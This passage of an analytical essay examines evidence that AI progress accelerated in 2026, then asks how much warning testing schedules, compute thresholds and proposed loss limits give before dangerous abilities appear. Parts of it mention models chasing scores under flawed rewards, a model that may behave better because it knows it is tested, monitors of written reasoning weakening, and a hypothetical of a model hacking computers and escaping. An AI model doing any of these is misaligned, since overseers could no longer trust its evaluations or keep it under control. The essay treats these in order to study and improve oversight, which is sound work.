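Here n is the number of models, k is the number of parameters, and a lower value is better. With ten models, a line with a bend at an unknown date has to reduce the squared error by at least 37 percent to score better than a straight line, or by at least 50 percent if it also includes a jump. The post also repeats the comparison thousands of times, deleting a random fifth of the data each time, to measure how often the bent line still scores better.

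Data from more models helps more than better statistics. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added unreleased models to the plot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but the unreleased models do not fit that pattern. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's figures, and *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) refits the plot in several ways.

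| Analysis | New slope divided by old slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.5 | 1.86 |
| Anthropic, break at Opus 4.6 | 4.28 |
| METR, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range across analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos plus a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos, new slope ten weeks later | 1.69 |

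The fits all show that progress sped up, but they differ on how much. dprkay's versions suggest that part of the apparent doubling could be a jump. Mythos Preview's larger size is one reason to expect a jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model is on trend given its size and the time since earlier models, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was itself a break. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Size could still have caused a jump, because a developer can train a larger model without increasing compute faster than before.

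Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even with full data, a curve's good fit to past progress would be a poor guide to future progress. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's measurements of AI progress. The curves matched past data about equally well, but their projections diverged sharply.

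### One acceleration at each company

The slope of the frontier on Epoch AI's public index, the ECI, had already roughly doubled once, in 2024. To identify the kind of change, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data and tested how well each predicted later models. Across the three measures that accelerated, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so this break was both a jump and a change of slope.

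nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began that year, later compared this break with the one in METR's report. On this reading, the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed none until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, which may have happened when it began to use reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale.

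Suppose OpenAI's pace doubled from 10 to 20 points a year in 2024, and Anthropic's doubled from 12 to 24 in late 2025. The frontier, set by whichever company is ahead, would advance at 20 points a year while OpenAI led and at 24 once Anthropic overtook it, even though both had doubled their pace. This may be why METR found a smaller acceleration when it included all developers. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

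METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance with research accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Growth in the share of compute used for reinforcement learning could also explain the acceleration, but developers can raise that share only so far. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. If AI assistance is the main cause, however, better models should keep the pace high or raise it further.

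Reinforcement learning probably doesn't fully explain the 2026 break, because Anthropic's pretraining loss also began to fall faster that year, and reinforcement learning barely changes pretraining loss. The break that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss, by contrast, doesn't appear in the ECI or METR's index. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarizes, METR hypothesizes that the balance between better next-token prediction and better use of output tokens has varied among OpenAI's models.

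### ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than an index. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments, while frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

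The steepness of the test could explain much of the rise on the standard setup. If ARC-AGI-3 had the original ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a rise from 1 to 70.3 percent would take a gain of about 26 index points. Models would gain about 19 points in eight months at the recent pace of 29 points a year, which dprkay reads from METR's plot of the AECI. So either ARC-AGI-3 is steeper, with a slope of at least 0.28, or the models improved more on this test than in general. The calculation is rough because it treats AECI and ECI points as equal. Developers may also have started training for the test after it became public; dprkay notes that benchmarks and training may influence each other.

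The setup accounts for the other 29.7 points, since the model was the same in both November runs. A setup is the software around a model that controls things like what information the model receives and how much it can remember. The published scores don't show how the March models would have done with November's adapted setup. If they would have scored 20 percent, part of the ability was already there in March and the standard setup hid it. If they would still have scored under 1 percent, most of the improvement came from the models. Comparing March's score with the 100 percent mixes the effects of the model and the setup.

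A restrictive test setup can also hide an acceleration. The one measure on which Epoch AI found no speed-up was based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a break.

### Benchmarks and workplace tasks

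Many of these benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can check. To compare them with real work, researchers often use METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

horizon at success rate p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the horizon at 50 percent success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the horizon at 80 percent success is a quarter of h.

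In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the ECI estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the ECI estimate was 26.7 hours, while the companies' figures were about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

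Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, for example because a file is missing. If 15 percent of workplace tasks are impossible, a model must succeed on 94 percent of the rest to reach 80 percent overall. With β equal to 1, its 80 percent horizon then falls from h/4 to h/16. For Opus 4.6, whose 80 percent horizon on METR's tasks was roughly a tenth of its 50 percent horizon, the same 15 percent would make the 80 percent horizon about ten times shorter. But a constant share of impossible tasks would not slow the growth of the horizon, so it can't explain why the gap is widening.

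In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in March and 46 percent in October. If researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate rises more slowly than the agents' ability. That might explain the contrast with ARC-AGI-3 over nearly the same months, though the contrast is large. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) treats OpenAI's data as evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, because OpenAI researchers used far more AI from July onwards while the number of experiments per researcher nearly levelled off.

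Time horizons also distort the pace of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. A steadily improving model would therefore pass through that range quickly, and its horizon would seem to jump. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder than going from 3 to 30 minutes, although both are tenfold increases.

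A few tasks can change the estimate when time horizons are long. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR instead counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's scores improved, but its horizon fell to 9 hours because the fitted curve became steeper.

Automatic checks can also pass work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This affects the level of the scores more than their trend, unless the share of rejected fixes changes.

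*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes METR's November 2026 update, which added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite. Models continued to improve exponentially on some kinds of task, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that task.

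## Limits, thresholds and tests: how much warning they give

Warning time is the time between the first detectable sign of an ability and when the ability becomes reliable enough to matter. It depends on how the ability improves, how many attempts testers make, how often they test, and how long a developer waits before using a new model.

### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a dangerous task has 20 steps, all of which must go right, and errors are independent. Today's best model fails each step 30 percent of the time, and this rate halves every six months. The chance of completing the task is then

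success = (1 − 0.3 · 2^(−months/6))^20

| Month | Failure rate per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.08% |
| 6 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 12 | 7.5% | 21% |
| 18 | 3.75% | 47% |
| 24 | 1.9% | 68% |

If the ability starts to matter when the model succeeds half the time, the model reaches that point at about month 19. How much warning a tester gets depends on how many attempts they run.

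| Attempts per test | Month when a success becomes 95% likely | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 6 months |
| 100 | 5 | 13 months |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 17 months |
| 3,750 | 0 | 19 months |

Going from 10 to 100 attempts adds about eight months of warning, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only four. Testing the steps separately takes less work. A hundred trials of single steps at the start would show a failure rate of 30 percent, give or take about 5 points, and another hundred six months later would show that it had roughly halved. The tester could then extend the trend to month 19 without seeing the model complete the task. If the task had 40 steps instead of 20, the predicted date would move by only six months. But the tester has to know the steps and be able to set up each one without running the earlier ones.

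Waiting for a 50 percent success rate is too late if an attacker can retry many times with little effort. At month 6, an attacker who makes 100 attempts will probably succeed, so a tester who also makes 100 attempts gets no warning. A tester who makes 3,750 attempts can expect to see a success about five months before that attacker does.

More attempts don't help if the ability depends on a single circuit that forms within one training run. Suppose the circuit forms during one day of a 100-day run, and a model without it succeeds once in a billion attempts. A million attempts on the checkpoint from the day before would have a 0.1 percent chance of producing a success. Testing a checkpoint every ten days would reveal the ability at most ten days after it formed. Internal progress measures might reveal it sooner, but most of them require knowledge of the finished mechanism. Barez and colleagues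 warn that the gap between models' abilities and researchers' understanding of how they work may widen as models grow.

### Tests on a schedule

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute is the computing power that a model would have needed to perform as well with older training methods. The three-month rule was meant to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. A revision in October 2024 lengthened that interval to six months.

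A schedule like this works if little can change between two tests. In the twenty-step example, success could rise from 4 to 21 percent in six months, which still leaves time to react. But the same interval covers much more progress when the pace increases. At the rates Cotra and colleagues fitted to OpenAI's models, three months of progress lowered the loss by 0.0055 before February 2026 and by 0.039 afterwards, so three months now lower it as much as 21 months did before. A schedule based on effective compute adjusts to this, because faster progress brings the next test sooner. Forecasts from fine-tuning have reached about one fourfold step ahead, so a developer that skipped a test would have little evidence to rely on.

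Developers' current frameworks put more weight on what a model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers have published frameworks that specify in advance which abilities they consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. These frameworks also describe how and when the developer will test for these abilities, and how the results affect decisions about development and release. In one possible test, novices simulate a core sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. If evaluators also recorded how far each novice got, they could see progress on the separate steps before anyone completed the sequence.

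### Compute thresholds

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26, as 机器之心 reports.

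A compute threshold can be applied earlier than any test of the model, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a run will use before it starts. But the threshold doesn't show which abilities will appear, and it gives reliable warning only if a given ability always takes about the same amount of compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for an ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. A law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would stop covering it long before then.

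This is already a practical problem, since most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run, although computing power would still matter for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25. On the assumption above, the lower threshold would postpone the problem by about two years.

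### Common limits on loss

Pachocki's proposal would base limits on what compute achieves instead of how much is used. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's example of a milestone, which is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow. Pachocki expects today's monitors and other forms of auditing to get worse as the loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested.

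A loss limit has an advantage over ability tests because it doesn't require anyone to know which ability is coming or have a test for it. Pachocki admits to not knowing what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers can also measure the loss before reinforcement learning begins. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

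The limit would give warning only if dangerous abilities depend mainly on loss and the developers set the limit high enough, and neither is certain. If an ability appears at a loss of 0.71, a limit of 0.70 is too late, even if the loss falls smoothly.

The problem of comparing developers is easier to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. A single limit on loss per token would therefore stop an Anthropic model earlier than an equally good OpenAI model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing all developers, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the text would remove most of the tokenizer's effect.

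### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan mainly objects that a loss limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Faisal reports that Kaplan thinks a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do but sets no upper limit on its abilities.

Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a training objective other than predicting the next token. A developer could get a worse score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the result. Larsen and colleagues agree that a limit would need either good faith or competent auditors, who would read the training code and data and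 train the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities. Even then it may be unclear what counts as cheating, since a developer can have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or its training objective.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because one badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

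As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at the same time. In an automated audit, the score for misaligned behaviour fell as the base model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it was being observed. The comparison also varies the base model, whereas the question is what happens when developers increase reinforcement learning. Pachocki has the opposite worry about stronger base models, since OpenAI has found that models can do more without written reasoning as their loss falls. Kaplan accepts that finding but expects the monitoring models to get stronger as well.

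Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- a capability index taken after post-training, such as the ECI
- direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring
- the extent to which AI is speeding up AI research

An index takes time to show a change of pace. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of speed within two to three months, although the method also produces false alarms. Suppose that in the twenty-step example, the failure rate halves every three months instead of every six from month 6 onward. By month 9, when the index shows the change, the model completes the task 21 percent of the time. It reaches 50 percent about three and a half months later.

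The rest of Kaplan's plan depends less on gradual progress. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's and can test unreleased models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before they use it for AI research. A waiting period guarantees some time for testing even if an ability appeared suddenly during training. It doesn't help if the tests miss the ability, or if the model can cause harm during testing.

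### How much time a loss limit would buy

Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate roughly how far a loss limit would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, the models improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the pace, if the result carries over to the leading companies' closed models.

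For example, at the frontier's usual pace of 13.3 ECI points a year, an ability 20 points above today's best open model would take 18 months to arrive. With perplexity frozen, it would take about 35 months (24 to 52 across the confidence interval). The added delay could be shorter in practice, because developers who couldn't improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov also doubts that the trend would stay the same under such a limit. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training on existing base models could already produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better systems despite the limit.

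A limit could also make later progress more abrupt, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that nobody used at full scale while it was in force. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic raises this problem too. If research continued at its 2026 pace for a year under a limit, the first large model trained afterwards could have a loss 0.156 lower than the last one. At the rate before February 2026, a fall of that size would have taken seven years. Small models trained with the new methods could give some warning, but the improvement at full scale would still come all at once.

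Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, arguing that the delay is useful in itself and that developers could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer a version that also restricts research on better pretraining methods, so that less unused progress builds up.

### The 2021 debate over takeoff

The disagreement over what people can foresee from a smooth curve is older than these proposals. In 2021, Yudkowsky debated it with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected a gradual takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano had earlier proposed a test, under which takeoff is gradual if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year.

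In a discussion of GPT-3, one participant pointed out that its perplexity was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that no one could predict from the trend at what perplexity a model would be able to hack computers and escape onto the internet. Gwern suspected that the perplexity curve was smooth because it averaged hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs.

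Yudkowsky agreed, and compared the trend to a smooth record of human brain size, from which no one could have predicted when people would land on the moon. Christiano was willing to forecast benchmarks, revenue and the jobs AI would do, and asked Yudkowsky to propose other measurable quantities if those were the wrong ones. They had trouble agreeing on a bet. Yudkowsky conceded that the important milestones are hard to define in advance. Another participant found it suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure and the abrupt ones were not.

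Both views fit the twenty-step task. The failure rate per step follows the kind of steady trend Christiano wanted to extend, while someone watching only for completed tasks sees almost nothing for months and then a rapid rise. The trend can be used to predict when the milestone will arrive because the example specifies the number of steps. In 2021 nobody had a similar formula linking perplexity to hacking, and nobody has published one since.

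Gwern's suspicion has held up well in artificial tasks, where many sudden gains do add up to a smooth loss, and partly in the Pythia models. Warning may still be possible. Suppose a task needs 20 skills, each of which arrives all at once. The model fails every attempt until it has the last skill, so a tester would see no progress even in a million attempts. But a tester who checked the skills one by one would find 5 of them, then 12, then 19. Warning is harder to get when a task depends on only one new skill, or when nobody has listed the skills it needs.

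### What a tester should do

If a jump comes mainly from the metric, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued about arithmetic, testers should measure more finely by giving credit for separate steps, recording the probability of the right answer alongside accuracy, and making enough attempts to detect success rates well below 1 percent. They should also report the number of attempts behind any score of zero, because zero successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true rate of almost 3 percent.

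The physics models give testers a reason to experiment with the training setup, because a flat score can't show whether a network lacks data or has enough but hasn't learned the rule. A tester can try other training methods or brief fine-tuning to see whether the ability appears. Varying the diversity of the data at several model sizes would show whether the change gets sharper as models grow. Where possible, the tester should train several small models with different seeds, since one unlucky run can fail to produce an ability that most runs would.

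Scaling research supports making written forecasts before each large training run. A developer would use smaller models to predict the large model's loss and its score on named tasks, with hints or fine-tuning where the smaller models score near zero, and state what result would count as a failure. The forecast has to hold post-training fixed or include it explicitly. If the large model's results fall outside the predicted range, it needs closer testing before anyone uses it.

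More varied training tasks were enough to move the in-context learning models from memorizing to a general method. A testing schedule tied to model size, compute or loss can miss a change like this in the training mixture, so such a change should also trigger a test.
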